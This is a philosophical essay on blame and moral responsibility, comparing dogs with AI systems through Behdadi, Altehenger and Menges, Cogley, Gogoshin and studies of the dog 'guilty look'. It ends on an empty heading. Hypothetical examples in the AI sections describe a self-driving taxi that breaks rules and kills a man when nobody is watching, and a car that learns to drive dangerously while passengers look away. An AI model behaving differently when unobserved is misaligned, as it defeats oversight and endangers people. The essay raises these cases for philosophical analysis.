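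She thinks not, partly because animals don't get angry with everyone who gets in their way. Knuckles, a chimpanzee with cerebral palsy at a sanctuary in Florida, doesn't seem aware of what the others expect of him, and they put up with him. Animals also make peace with each other, which people don't try to do with a printer. Gordo and Willy B, two chimpanzees at another sanctuary, tried to bite off each other's fingers in a fight. The next morning Gordo approached, panting in a friendly way, and offered Willy B his fingers and toes.

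Simoneau-Gilbert admits there are simpler explanations. Chimpanzees may tolerate weak or young companions as part of looking after them, and Gordo may only have been signaling that he wouldn't bite again. She finds it more plausible that such animals have expectations about how others ought to behave, because they put more effort into reconciling with the companions they value most. But an animal has more reason to repair a more valuable relationship, whether or not it thinks anyone did wrong.

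Punishment by a bystander might be better evidence than punishment by the victim, who may simply be annoyed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the evidence for bystander punishment in animals as mixed at best, and the clearest case is the cleaner fish. The bystander dogs that Behdadi describes comfort the victim, which suggests concern for the victim but not disapproval of the attacker. This isn't a serious objection, since people often don't punish on behalf of others either. But it means that the case that dogs make demands of one another rests mainly on how the victim and the offender interact.

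### Blame from those who are not to blame

In the 2024 paper on participant anger, Behdadi suggests how to tell a demand from mere frustration, and distinguishes the claimant, who blames someone, from the defendant, who is blamed. Philosophers who ask whether dogs are moral agents usually ask only whether they can be defendants. Behdadi argues that toddlers and dogs can be claimants even if they are rightly exempt from most or all blame themselves. This revises the 2021 paper, in which anyone entirely exempt from blame, such as a young child, did not count as a participant.

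Behdadi gives two examples. Nour, who is three, watches her father bake a cake. He promises that she can lick the frosting off the beaters, but then rinses them in the sink out of habit. She pouts, frowns and cries angrily at him. Molly, a dog, is resting on the couch when a visitor reaches for her head. She ducks away and licks her snout. When he keeps trying, she pins back her ears, then growls and finally snaps at the air.

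Nour and Molly may only be frustrated. Behdadi follows the philosopher Colleen Macnamara in treating blame as an emotion that carries a message. Someone who blames another person sees that person's action as offensive and wants a response to the complaint, so blame and frustration tend to end differently. A driver who kicks a log that is blocking the road doesn't expect it to respond, and will calm down once the road is clear. Someone who blames a person calms down when that person shows that he has understood.

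Nour does well on this test. She will probably stay angry if her father laughs at her or sends her to her room. He can't get the frosting back, but she may calm down if he says he is sorry he forgot. An apology doesn't get her the frosting she wants, so frustration can't be the whole explanation of her anger. Nour is imaginary, but Behdadi cites studies suggesting that real children of about her age recognize apologies and respond well to them.

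Molly's case is less clear. Behdadi points out that she would kill or avoid a mosquito without warning, but she gives the visitor several polite signals and turns hostile only when he ignores them. She is certainly communicating with him, but a dog that only wanted the hand to go away would also have reason to growl, because visitors, unlike mosquitoes, respond to growls. Behdadi suggests that the visitor could show he has understood by backing away, lowering his head and speaking softly. If Molly then relaxed, it might be because he had acknowledged her complaint, or just because his hand was gone.

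A better test would separate wanting an apology from wanting the pressure to stop. Suppose a man treads on Molly's paw and lifts his foot at once. If she stays upset while he ignores her but settles when he crouches down and speaks gently, she wanted more than an end to the pressure on her paw. She might still be looking only for a sign that he is safe, but that is closer to wanting an apology than to wanting the pressure to stop.

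Behdadi also cites evidence that dogs distinguish accidents from deliberate acts, but this doesn't show that dogs feel resentment. A man who kicks a dog on purpose is more likely to hurt it again than one who trips over it, so even a dog that cared only about avoiding pain should be warier of him.

Another objection is that every claimant must also be a defendant. McKenna compares the two roles to speaking and understanding a language, which depend on the same competence. If Molly understands norms well enough to blame the visitor, it seems that others should be able to blame her. Behdadi accepts that both roles depend on the same basic abilities, but denies that two parties must be equally answerable to each other. A toddler left alone with freshly baked cookies will find it much harder than an adult would to resist eating one, so it would be unfair to hold her to the same standard.

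Molly and the visitor differ in a similar way. He can ask her owner how dogs like people to greet them, or read a book about it, but Molly can't look up why people object when she jumps on them. Behdadi therefore calls dogs and toddlers "claimant-heavy" participants, who have more complaints to make than to answer. This seems a fair reply to McKenna, but it leaves Molly open to a little blame, at least when she breaks a rule she understands and could have kept.

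### Whether the approach assumes what it should prove

A Kantian who follows Korsgaard might say that dogs can't hold one another *morally* responsible, because they can't reflect on what they ought to do. In the 2021 paper, Behdadi replies that this seems to beg the question, since it assumes the capacity-focused approach. But the Kantian could say the same of Behdadi, who assumes that people are moral agents because they take part in moral responsibility practices. The Kantian thinks people can take part in these practices only because they can reflect. She could accept everything Behdadi says about canine play and still conclude that dogs have a practice with rules, but not a moral one.

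Behdadi has an independent argument against requiring reflection. Psychologists have found that people make many moral judgments automatically, and that the reasons they give afterward often aren't what moved them. If people reflect so little, it seems odd to demand reflection from dogs. These findings are a problem for anyone who thinks that people usually reflect before they act, but less so for Jefferson, who requires only that people be able to understand moral reasons. The man in the cafeteria can explain that somebody pushed him, and the woman can decide whether to believe it, whereas Jethro can't add anything to his bow. Much of the disagreement is about whether this difference matters.

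Some rules of play, such as bowing before wrestling, may also be no more moral than table manners. The rule against biting too hard is more plausibly moral, so Behdadi's case is strongest if dogs hold one another responsible for only a few things, mainly hurting each other.

Behdadi grants that the arguments "leave room for reasonable disagreement", since a critic may reject the practice-focused approach. Behdadi also leaves open how much canine moral agency matters for human practices and to what extent canine practices can include people.

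If Behdadi is right, forward-looking theorists would have to consider blame among dogs as well as blame directed at them. Behdadi suggests that canine practices, like human ones, could be justified by the kind of agency they develop. A puppy that learns from others' reactions to its rough play becomes more sensitive to norms and a better member of its group. Vargas justifies human blame in much the same way. To avoid saying that dogs are right to blame each other, he would have to argue that the puppy is learning only how to play, not how to respond to moral considerations.

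### Whether a dog and its owner share a practice

Ferrin, whose work Delon discusses, distinguishes accountability within a species from accountability across species. She thinks some animals resent and forgive each other, and are probably responsible to each other. But people usually can't hold them responsible, because people and animals communicate poorly and share too little social life. On this view, a wolf that bites too hard in play is responsible to other wolves, but not to a person watching from a distance.

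The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for views that make moral agency relative to a species. If moral judgment stopped at the species boundary, it would be hard to explain why people praised the gorilla Binti Jua for protecting a human child. Ferrin can avoid this difficulty because she thinks people can recognize the moral worth of an animal's action even when they can't hold the animal accountable.

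The obstacles she describes are practical, and Delon suggests that accountability across species would make sense wherever people and animals overcame them. Dogs and their owners are good candidates for this. Simoneau-Gilbert cites research suggesting that dogs understand about 30 words on average and that some try to make up with people who have scolded them.

Dogs may also make demands of people. Nautilus describes an experiment at the University of Vienna, led by Friederike Range, in which dogs that got worse rewards than their partners refused to keep performing tricks, perhaps in protest at the unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that animals in such experiments may instead be disappointed by how the experimenter treats them, whatever their partners get. This explanation would still be useful to Behdadi, because the dog would have an expectation about how a person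 should treat it.

The encyclopedia also suggests that people and pets who live by "the rules of the house" might share a responsibility practice, in which either side can be claimant or defendant. This is plausible for some rules. For example, an owner who cries out and stops the game when the dog bites too hard is objecting to something other dogs also object to.

The chops are different, because the rule against taking them depends on who they belong to. Behdadi allows that a dog may not recognize human anger as blame, or may recognize it without knowing what it is being blamed for. Even a dog that understood both might find the temptation too strong. In Behdadi's example, owners can train a dog not to jump up on people even if it never understands the moral objection.

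The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks people should hold a well-trained dog somewhat accountable for biting a child, because such a dog can reliably follow rules. Behdadi thinks reliable obedience isn't enough, since training alone could produce it. But a dog that already responds to other dogs' protests about biting might also understand a person's protest about it.

An owner's scolding can therefore occasionally be something like blame. The best candidate is a sharp "ow" after a hard bite. The dog can tell what the owner is objecting to, and if it responds by playing more gently or trying to make up, the owner can let the matter drop. An owner who comes home to find the chops gone and shouts at the dog is much less likely to communicate a complaint.

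Behdadi's view also gives owners a reason, which Schlick and Smart did not consider, not to scold their dogs. People have bred domestic animals to be docile, and Behdadi worries that people may also be systematically suppressing the animals' complaints. When Molly growls at the visitor, her owner might scold her until she stops. Schlick and Smart could count that as an improvement in her conduct. But if the growl was a justified protest, the owner has corrected Molly when the visitor was at fault, and the visitor hasn't learned how to greet a dog.

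## The case for blaming AI systems

Owners sometimes scold a dog mostly for the benefit of other people. When a dog jumps up on a stranger in the park, its owner may shout at it so that the stranger can see she disapproves. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that benefits like this, together with others, give people a reason to blame AI systems. Their argument has two premises:

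1. Blaming people does several valuable things.
2. If blame would still do enough of these things to have a point when people aim it at another kind of entity, they have some reason to extend it to that kind.

"Some reason" is a modest conclusion, since other considerations may outweigh it. Altehenger and Menges also separate whether it makes sense to blame AI systems from whether the systems are blameworthy. They use "blame" broadly, for almost any negative reaction to something bad about someone or what he did. Shouting, silent resentment, and calmly unfriending someone on social media all count.

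Altehenger and Menges apply the argument only to AI systems that are agents in a minimal sense, which they take from the philosopher Christian List. Such a system has states that represent how things are and states that work like goals, and it acts on its surroundings to pursue those goals. They assume that many existing AI systems qualify. Toddlers and many animals also qualify, and Altehenger and Menges think it is an open question whether toddlers and animals are blameworthy, or whether blaming them makes sense.

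### What blame could do when aimed at a machine

One purpose people have in blaming is retribution, and Altehenger and Menges think that blaming AI fails to achieve it. They doubt that harming the guilty is good in itself. They also doubt that blame could harm an AI system, since it would have to cause painful experiences, frustrate a desire, set back an interest or lower the system's quality of life. They see little sign that blame would have any of these effects on present systems, which they take to lack consciousness.

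Altehenger and Menges are more hopeful that blame could change an AI system's behavior. The system would have to recognize blame as blame and change because of it, and they describe two ways this could happen. In the first, reprogramming, the system registers a number of complaints and alerts a human supervisor, who decides whether they are fair and, if so, alters the system's priorities. In the second, machine learning, developers train the system on many examples of blame, and it then uses any new blame to update its record of desirable responses. Both have technical difficulties, but Altehenger and Menges see no obstacle in principle, because using blame as feedback is just a form of learning.

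Blaming an AI system is much like scolding a dog only in machine learning, where the blame itself changes the learner. Suppose passengers complain that a self-driving car passes too close to cyclists, and an engineer increases the distance it keeps. The complaints changed the car by informing the engineer, much as a neighbor's angry letter may lead an owner to quiet a dog. A calm report would have worked just as well. Even in machine learning, anger is useful only if it carries information, such as how serious the mistake was.

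Altehenger and Menges add that AI systems may be easier to correct than people. A man whose wife blames him for drinking may agree with her and drink again the next evening. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or *akrasia*. Altehenger and Menges say an AI system has no such weakness, so its behavior will change once it has learned its lesson. People also respond to blame by blaming someone else, which "a well-programmed AI" can avoid.

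This may be true of the step from learning to acting, but a system can also learn the wrong lesson. If passengers complain only about the dangerous driving they notice, the car might learn to drive dangerously while they are looking at their phones. The dog that takes the chops only when its master is out has the same fault, which isn't weakness of will. A system that always acts on what it has learned would show this fault more reliably than a person would. We would need experiments to find out how often real systems learn such lessons. The point about blaming others is weaker still, because "well-programmed" assumes that the programmers have already succeeded, and a well-brought-up person doesn't blame others either.

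People also blame one another to start a conversation about what went wrong, in which the wrongdoer can explain, justify himself or ask for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges thought this was implausible with the AI systems of the time, because even the designers couldn't tell why a system had reached one conclusion and not another. In a footnote they said much the same of ChatGPT, and added that it was unclear whether such a system could ask for forgiveness or receive it. The journal accepted their paper in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, and this part is now out of date. Unlike dogs, chatbots can answer blame in words, and they now routinely respond to a complaint with an explanation, a defense or an apology, and often with a better answer. The explanation may not describe what produced the first answer, but people's explanations often don't either. It is still unclear whether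 a chatbot's apology expresses anything like regret.

The main argument about conversation doesn't depend on any of this. People still discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders and German Nazis, who are dead and can't reply, and these discussions help the living recognize moral reasons. In the same way, Altehenger and Menges argue, people can talk to one another about a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its customers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians.

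They say something similar about protest and signaling. People who protest put on record that someone's conduct was unacceptable, and they can do this even if the wrongdoer is a dictator who will never hear of it. People also signal to others which norms they care about when they blame someone. Vargas and David Shoemaker, who developed this idea, point out that people often blame someone behind his back, so the signal needn't reach him. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers before others. A customer who reacts angrily shows that she opposes racism and sides with the people the robot has kept waiting, whether or not it understands her.

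There can be a point in blaming slaveholders and dictators who are out of reach, but they could have understood the complaint. It doesn't follow that there is a point in blaming something that could never have understood it. Without blaming the robot, the customer might do as much for the other guests by saying loudly that its behavior is racist and that the restaurant should be ashamed of itself. Smart would say that she had dispraised the robot and blamed the restaurant.

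Altehenger and Menges bring in pets when they discuss the last function of blame, managing relationships. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that blaming someone means seeing that their attitudes have damaged a relationship and revising one's own attitudes in response. Altehenger and Menges illustrate this with Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*. If Stevens drew up the staff plan carelessly, his employer might give the job to someone else. Similarly, if an AI system drew up the plan and, after working well for a long time, began to put searching for bargains first, its users might stop relying on it and order a new one.

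Someone might object that Stevens is human. Altehenger and Menges reply that people also revise their relationships with companies and charities, for example by giving less to a charity that has misused their money. In case the objector says that companies and charities consist of human beings, Altehenger and Menges also give the example of pets. Owners expect a pet not to hurt them and, depending on the animal, to obey them. When a pet doesn't meet these expectations, it makes sense for its owner to want to play with it less. Altehenger and Menges think the owner of a toy robot or a care robot could reasonably respond the same way.

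The example shows that people can revise a relationship with a nonhuman, but not every revision is blame. Stevens's employer would also give the staff plan to someone else if Stevens were going blind. An owner may stop playing with an old dog that snaps because its hips hurt, without blaming it. The employer blames Stevens only if he thinks Stevens didn't care enough about doing the job well, so an AI system's faulty staff plan calls for blame only if the system can fail to care in a similar way.

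### Whether the argument also covers dogs

Campbell's dog is an agent in List's minimal sense, and blaming it would serve most of the purposes Altehenger and Menges assign to blame. Blame may stop the dog from stealing again. The family can discuss the theft, the master can protest about his lunch, and guests can see that he disapproves. If their argument gives people some reason to blame a self-driving car, it also gives them some reason to blame the dog. Altehenger and Menges don't draw this conclusion, but they could accept it fairly easily, since other reasons may nearly always outweigh the reason to blame dogs.

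The obvious reason not to blame a dog is that blame can hurt it. According to Altehenger and Menges, people object to blaming the blameless largely because it is unfair to harm them. If blame does not harm an AI system, this objection does not apply, and the benefits of blame might be enough to justify it even if no AI system is ever blameworthy. Their argument therefore supports shouting at a car, which it cannot hurt, more strongly than shouting at a dog.

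To test whether the two cases differ only in harm, suppose the master waits until the dog is asleep in another room and then tells his wife that it is a selfish thief. This doesn't hurt the dog, and it may make the master feel better. But if he means it, he is still mistaken, because the dog had no idea that the chops were his. Removing the harm answers one objection to blaming the dog, but not Campbell's. Altehenger and Menges can agree, since they say that blame is *fully* appropriate only if its target also deserves it. The same must then hold for the car. Blaming it may be permissible because blame doesn't hurt it, but that doesn't make the car guilty of anything.

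Blame is also more useful with AI systems for practical reasons. A supervisor can change an AI system's priorities directly, and one complaint may lead a manufacturer to change every car of the same model, whereas scolding one dog does not change any others. These differences do not affect whether the target deserves blame.

### Whether a self-driving taxi can be ruthless

A companion paper, *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024), addresses at least part of the question of desert. It argues that some AI systems are blameworthy in Watson's attributability sense, meaning that what they do reflects badly on them. People who blame an AI system in this sense disapprove of what it did, but needn't be angry or think that it deserves punishment.

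Their main example compares Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also to maximize profit. Late one night, Travis finds a man lying in a narrow lane. He can't drive around him, and stopping or turning back would take time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is watching, so he drives over the man. Tesber has learned that obeying traffic rules usually serves its goal, but that breaking them can be more efficient when nobody is watching. In the same situation, it detects the man, registers that nobody will find out, and drives over him. Travis is plainly ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that if he is to blame because he doesn't care about the man, then so is Tesber.

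Many people would say that Tesber "doesn't care" only metaphorically. The paper's reply uses a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which caring about something means desiring it for its own sake. On the same theory, someone is blameworthy for an act if the act is explained by a desire for something bad or by the lack of a desire for something good, such as not killing people.

So Tesber must be capable of having desires. Arpaly and Schroeder think that a desire is a feature of a learning system. When Louis dances with Ella and steps back at the right moment, she smiles. Seeing her smile makes his brain more likely to release a signal that strengthens whatever led to the step. On their theory, Louis's desire for people to smile at him is just the fact that his learning works this way. Many AI systems also learn through rewards, and if signs of profit strengthen the processes in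 Tesber that led to the profit, then on this theory Tesber desires profit. Altehenger and colleagues also consider theories that identify desires with dispositions to act, or with states whose function is to cause certain behavior. They argue that any version broad enough to include infants and animals will include some AI systems. They think it is still an open question whether AI systems can have desires if desires are dispositions to feel pleasure.

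The lack of a good desire must also *explain* what Tesber did. Crops may fail because the rains didn't come, but nobody would say they failed because aliens didn't make every creature on Earth immortal, even if that would have saved them. The difference is that rain was a realistic possibility. Tesber's programmers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people, and it would then have stopped, so the lack of this desire explains why it didn't stop.

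Altehenger and colleagues use this condition to excuse dogs and toddlers. They say biology makes it unrealistic that a dog could have acquired a desire as sophisticated as the desire not to kill people, so the lack of that desire doesn't explain what the dog does, any more than the absence of helpful aliens explains a bad harvest. They add that even if dogs did turn out to be blameworthy, this wouldn't be so bad, because blameworthiness in this sense doesn't justify treating them harshly.

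They need the fallback because a dog that plays too roughly might well have cared about hurting puppies if it had grown up with gentler companions. Awkwardly, the condition would also excuse the indifference of a man so callous from birth that nothing could have made him care about others, just as it excuses the dog's. Yet Altehenger and colleagues answer the worry that Travis might be a psychopath by saying that many philosophers think psychopaths can be blameworthy in exactly this sense.

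Rowlands would ask what Tesber understands. Travis knows that a man is about to die and what that means. Tesber might represent the man only as an obstacle that it can drive over without losing time. If so, it is hard to see what Tesber is being ruthless about. This need not be true of every AI system. A taxi built around a current language model could probably say a lot about why it is wrong to run people over, which would make it more like Travis than any dog is.

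The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä raise another objection, that robots can't be responsible because engineers gave them their characters, much as a manipulator might implant someone's values. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis is ruthless whether a bad childhood or evil neuroscientists made him that way. His history may make it unfair to punish him, but he is still ruthless. The same reply would apply to a dog whose breeder had made it vicious.

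Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire is a problem for the claim that blame can't harm AI. Altehenger and colleagues describe a computer-game character that learns from a player's approval, and say that on this theory it desires positive feedback. Negative feedback would presumably frustrate that desire, which Altehenger and Menges list as one way blame might do harm. They could reply that a frustrated desire doesn't matter morally if nobody feels the frustration. But then the difference in harm between the dog and the machine would depend entirely on whether the machine can feel anything, and blaming an AI system that could feel would require the same care as scolding a dog.

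### Machines designed to respond to blame

Engineers might also set out to build machines that respond to blame. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, argues that future military robots will need this ability. People learn how to behave in unfamiliar situations partly from other people's criticism, so a robot that has to work among people and tell soldiers from civilians must be able to learn from criticism too. Cogley calls the state that would make this possible "machine guilt", which doesn't require the robot to feel bad. The robot must represent that it has done wrong and how seriously, and this must cause it to revise how it rates its possible actions.

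Cogley is answering the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow thinks nobody could properly be punished for this, because the programmers and the commanding officer may have taken every reasonable care, and a machine that can't suffer can't be punished. Cogley replies that a robot with machine guilt would deserve blame, because it could respond as blame is meant to make wrongdoers respond, by acknowledging that it had acted wrongly and telling people that it was changing. Destroying or disabling it to express condemnation might not strictly be punishment, so Cogley calls this "punishment*". If people have to suffer only because the pain of guilt makes them improve, a robot's ability to improve without pain is an advantage.

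A scolding works on a dog partly because it is unpleasant, which gives the dog a reason to change. Cogley's robot wouldn't need the unpleasantness, which raises the question of why anyone should punish it. Cogley concedes that engineers could design it to revise its representations as soon as someone told it what it had done wrong. Blame would then improve the robot only by correcting those representations. Blame's other uses, such as showing the enemy that their deaths matter, would depend on how people saw it.

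People seem ready to hold robots accountable. In an experiment that Cogley describes, people played an object-finding game judged by a robot called Robovie. However many objects they found, Robovie insisted that they had found only five, and many of them argued with it. Afterward, 65 percent held it accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. But the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so the experiment doesn't show that the robot was in fact accountable.

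Blame may be cruder than Cogley supposes, even among people. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that it works largely by conditioning. If a man breaks a promise to help a friend move because he wants to watch the end of a match, his friend's resentment hurts. He then has a reason to keep his promises, but only to avoid resentment, and breaking them would be wrong even if nobody resented it. Since people can't see one another's motives, they reward good behavior whatever the motive. Gogoshin concludes that the capacity to follow moral norms reliably is enough for responsibility, so a robot with that capacity would be responsible even if it were insensitive to pain and disapproval.

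A good guide dog is hard to exclude by this standard because it reliably does what people expect of it in its role, though Behdadi would say that obedience isn't enough. Gogoshin suggests that anyone who dislikes counting robots as members of the moral community could add a condition, such as sentience. A sentience condition would exclude robots but still admit the dog.

Others divide responsibility into kinds, so that a machine can have one kind without the others. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) applies Shoemaker's version of this idea to AI, focusing more on how people might hold a system responsible than on what the system is like inside. Tigard admits that the result falls short of the responsibility people ascribe to each other. Sanctions may also stop working on systems more intelligent than the people who impose them, a problem that doesn't arise in dog training.

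More recently, Gogoshin has come to doubt whether blaming anyone or anything is worthwhile. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) cites research suggesting that blame can weaken people's motivation to improve. When animals or young children do harm, people set boundaries and come to terms with the harm without blame. Gogoshin thinks people can do the same with AI systems, which they can "readily" reform. Gogoshin's model is a change at Toyota that the philosopher Bruce Waller describes. The company used to fire workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so they hid small problems until the problems became large. When Toyota stopped blaming workers and treated each mistake as information about the system, quality improved.

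This is a serious challenge to Altehenger and Menges, because it suggests that blame may be a poor way to get the benefits they want from it. Even though an AI system won't hide a mistake out of shame, its engineers might. The Toyota case involves workers whose mistakes were mostly honest, though, so it is less useful for deciding what to do when a company knowingly sells a dangerous car.

### Whether blaming the system protects its makers

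People who are angry with the car may forget about the company behind it. Wasserziehr warns in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that treating AI as a moral agent hides the fact that it is a tool built by people with their own interests, and makes it easier for those people to dodge responsibility. Similarly, a man whose dog has bitten a child may shout at the dog so that nobody asks why it wasn't on a leash.

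Altehenger and Menges accept that this is a real danger and give three replies. First, the reason to blame an AI system is only one reason among others, so sometimes people should blame only the designer or the company. Second, in some cases no human is blameworthy, so there is nobody to shield. Third, it may sometimes be worth blaming the system even when a human is also at fault, because that person is absent and the victim needs support immediately. For example, the robot waiter's designer may be on another continent while the guests it ignored are still sitting in the restaurant.

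Researchers disagree about how often nobody but the machine is to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI doesn't create a gap in responsibility. If so, blaming the machine will usually shield someone else from blame. *Find the Gap* starts from Vargas's view that blame should build better agents. It finds this view promising at first for autonomous systems, but directs the blame at the people within those systems. They are the ones who can come to understand why a pedestrian's life matters more than a quick journey, and who decide what the next car will be like.

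Supporting a victim doesn't clearly require blaming the machine either. Another customer could tell the guests that they have been treated disgracefully, then ask for the manager. This would show them more solidarity than shouting at the robot, and it would direct the complaint to someone who can act on it.

An AI system and the people behind it can also both be blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues say that Tesber's designers may be blameworthy as well as Tesber, and Cogley holds that programmers and commanders who act wrongly should answer for their share. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* adds that society would still need strong incentives for safety, and compensation for victims. In principle, then, Tesber's guilt does not reduce its makers' guilt. The danger Wasserziehr describes is practical, since a company fighting a lawsuit has a reason to encourage people to be angry with the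 taxi.

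## What scolding and training change in a dog

Developers can learn from complaints what a self-driving taxi did wrong. It is harder to find out what a dog learns from a scolding. The dog may learn only that taking chops leads to shouting, or it may understand that it broke a rule against taking them. Jefferson takes the first view of punishing dogs, while Simoneau-Gilbert thinks a family dog can understand anger as a demand. If the second view is right, we might expect a dog to show some awareness of a misdeed before being scolded, and perhaps to keep a rule when nobody is there to scold it. Researchers have looked for both.

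### Conditioning, instruction and education

The ethicist Jon Garthoff (2024), in *Training an animal?*, distinguishes three kinds of learning. One of them, conditioning, requires no understanding. Ivan Pavlov rang a bell whenever he fed his dogs, until the bell alone made them salivate. Similarly, an owner who sprays a cat with water for nibbling a houseplant hopes the cat will connect the plant with getting wet. The spraying may discourage the cat, but Garthoff thinks it lacks something essential to human punishment, which is also meant to communicate that someone has done wrong.

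A trainer who teaches a dog to run an agility course is instructing it, which means talking to the dog and trying to improve its ability to work out what to do. Dogs know no grammar, but they understand what many words refer to. Education goes further and aims to produce someone who can explain things, debate reasons, and ask whether an action was justified. Parents are educating a child when they ask, "Do you really think it's OK to act that way?" Garthoff sees no strong evidence that any animal has the critical thinking or the concept of self that education requires.

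On this view, rebuking a frog is pointless because people can only condition it. A dog can come to understand how to act better, so it can transgress, and its owner may rebuke it for that. But it can't do moral wrong, because it has no conscience. As Garthoff puts it, "It may understand some of its behavior, but not its own mind." An owner who expects excuses or apologies is asking too much. The owner also has obligations to the dog, such as considering how it interpreted what happened. If the chops were on the floor where its bowl usually stands, it may have taken them for dinner.

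In *Animal Punishment and the Conditions of Responsibility* (2019), Garthoff compares the forms of punishment that suit animals with different mental capacities. The comparison is meant to prevent two mistakes. One is to treat human punishment as the only model, which makes punishment seem to require more intellect than it does. The other is to leave people's capacity for critical reasoning out of an account of human punishment, which makes it seem too much like what people do to dogs.

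Garthoff therefore has a middle category, as Rowlands does, but Garthoff's transgressors belong in it because of how they can learn, while Rowlands's moral subjects belong in it because of what motivates them. An animal could belong to one group without belonging to the other. A sheepdog might learn dozens of rules without caring about anyone, and an unteachable dog might still drag an injured companion out of the road. A theorist who wants a single category between thermostats and persons would have to choose one of these criteria or require both.

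Garthoff's examples also don't show that dogs understand prohibitions. A dog can understand how to use a new pet door without understanding that it *must not* do something. Trainers talk to their dogs, but that doesn't show how the dogs understand it, since people also talk to their cars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the underlying problem, which goes back to Wittgenstein: behavior can fit a rule without the rule guiding it.

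A dog might not need to think about a rule to follow it, though. The philosopher Kristin Andrews has proposed a model called "naïve normativity", in which an animal can follow rules with only a few social abilities and a sensitivity to what is appropriate in its group. This sensitivity can be purely emotional, so that the animal feels bad when it detects a breach and good when others conform. If dogs are like this, a dog that has broken a rule might feel bad before its owner finds out, and many owners believe they have seen this happen.

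### The guilty look

In one survey, 74 percent of dog owners said they could recognize guilt in their dogs, compared with 36 percent of horse owners. A dog with a "guilty look" crouches, puts its ears back, lowers its tail and looks away. In *Disambiguating the "guilty look"* (2009), Alexandra Horowitz tested what causes this look in 14 dogs. Owners forbade their dogs to eat a treat and left the room. Either the dog then ate the treat or the experimenter took it away. When the owners came back, some scolded their dogs and others gave them a friendly greeting.

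Horowitz found that dogs looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat, and that scolding produced the strongest response in the dogs that hadn't. She concluded that the look is a response to scolding and not a sign that the dog understands it has done wrong. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced by the dogs' action ...?*, suggest that the innocent dogs reacted more strongly because the scolding surprised them. If so, the dogs that ate the treat expected the scolding to some degree. This would mean they understood more than Horowitz concluded, but a dog can expect a scolding without thinking that it deserves one.

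Horowitz's experiment doesn't test some owners' claim that their dog looks guilty *before* they have found anything wrong. Hecht, Miklósi and Gácsi (2012) studied this claim with 64 dogs in Budapest in *Behavioral assessment and owner perceptions of behaviors associated with guilt in dogs*. According to Dog Law Reporter's *Do Dogs Display Guilt after Eating Forbidden Hot Dogs?* (2012), the owner and experimenter pretended to eat pieces of hot dog from a plate to show that the food was for humans. The owner later put the plate on a low table, told the dog to leave it alone, and went out for three minutes. When the owner returned, they could see the dog but not the plate, and had to say from the dog's greeting whether it had eaten the food.

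Of the 54 owners who gave an answer that could be right or wrong, 40 were right about whether their dog had eaten. But researchers who watched the videos without knowing what each dog had done found no difference between the greetings of dogs that had eaten and dogs that hadn't. The owners had also seen how their dogs behaved around the hot dogs earlier in the session, which gave them more information. Hecht and colleagues therefore looked separately at dogs that had eaten before their owners forbade it and obeyed afterward, since that history gave the owners little to go on. These owners did no better than chance. Dog Law Reporter objects to relying so heavily on one subset of the data. The objection is reasonable, because a real ability can easily fail to show up in a small group.

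At the end of the session, owners and dogs greeted each other again with no food in the room. According to Scientific American's *Do Dogs Feel Guilty?*, only the dogs that had disobeyed were more likely to go on acting guilty. This seems to support the owners' view, since those dogs might have had something like a bad conscience, but a recent scolding could explain the difference just as well, because owners who had seen the plate were free to scold the dogs that had eaten and praise the others.

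Ostojić and colleagues decided at random which dogs got to eat, which removed the clue that the owners in Hecht's study had. They tested 96 dogs in Croatia, mostly at home. Each owner put down a piece of food, forbade the dog to take it, and left. The experimenter then either let the dog eat the food or removed it. For half the dogs in each group, the experimenter put another piece in its place. The owner came back, watched the dog for ten seconds without speaking to it, and guessed what had happened.

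A dog that feels guilty should look guilty if it ate the food, even if there is a new piece on the floor. A dog that has merely learned that missing food means trouble should look guilty whenever the food is gone, even if someone else took it. The owners' guesses supported neither idea. Of the 48 owners whose dogs had eaten the food, 26 said their dog had done it, and so did 26 of the 48 whose dogs had not. Food on the floor also made no difference to the totals.

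This is good evidence that owners can't tell from a dog's greeting whether it has misbehaved, at least within ten seconds. It is weaker evidence that dogs have no sense of having broken a rule. Ostojić and colleagues point out that a stranger was in the room throughout, which may have made the dog forget the command. When a dog hesitated, the experimenter tapped the floor beside the food, and the dog might have taken that as permission. A dog could also feel bad without showing it. Hecht concludes only that the look does not "unto itself, signify knowledge of a misdeed".

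Dogs may keep acting guilty because owners then scold them less. In the Budapest survey, almost 92 percent of owners said their dogs sometimes acted guilty and that this meant the dog knew it had done wrong. About 59 percent of these owners said they scolded the dog less as a result. An owner who relents when the dog crouches is rewarding it for crouching, not for leaving the food alone. We usually take a friend's ashamed look as a sign that they have understood our complaint, but a dog with the same expression may only have noticed that someone is angry.

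The American Kennel Club warns that punishing a dog after discovering a mess is usually ineffective, because the dog is more likely to connect the punishment with the owner's reaction than with what it did earlier. Scolding Campbell's dog would therefore probably be ineffective if its master came home to an empty plate. The dog can connect the scolding with taking the chop much more easily if someone catches it with the chop in its mouth, and that case is enough for Campbell's argument.

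### Forbidden food when nobody is watching

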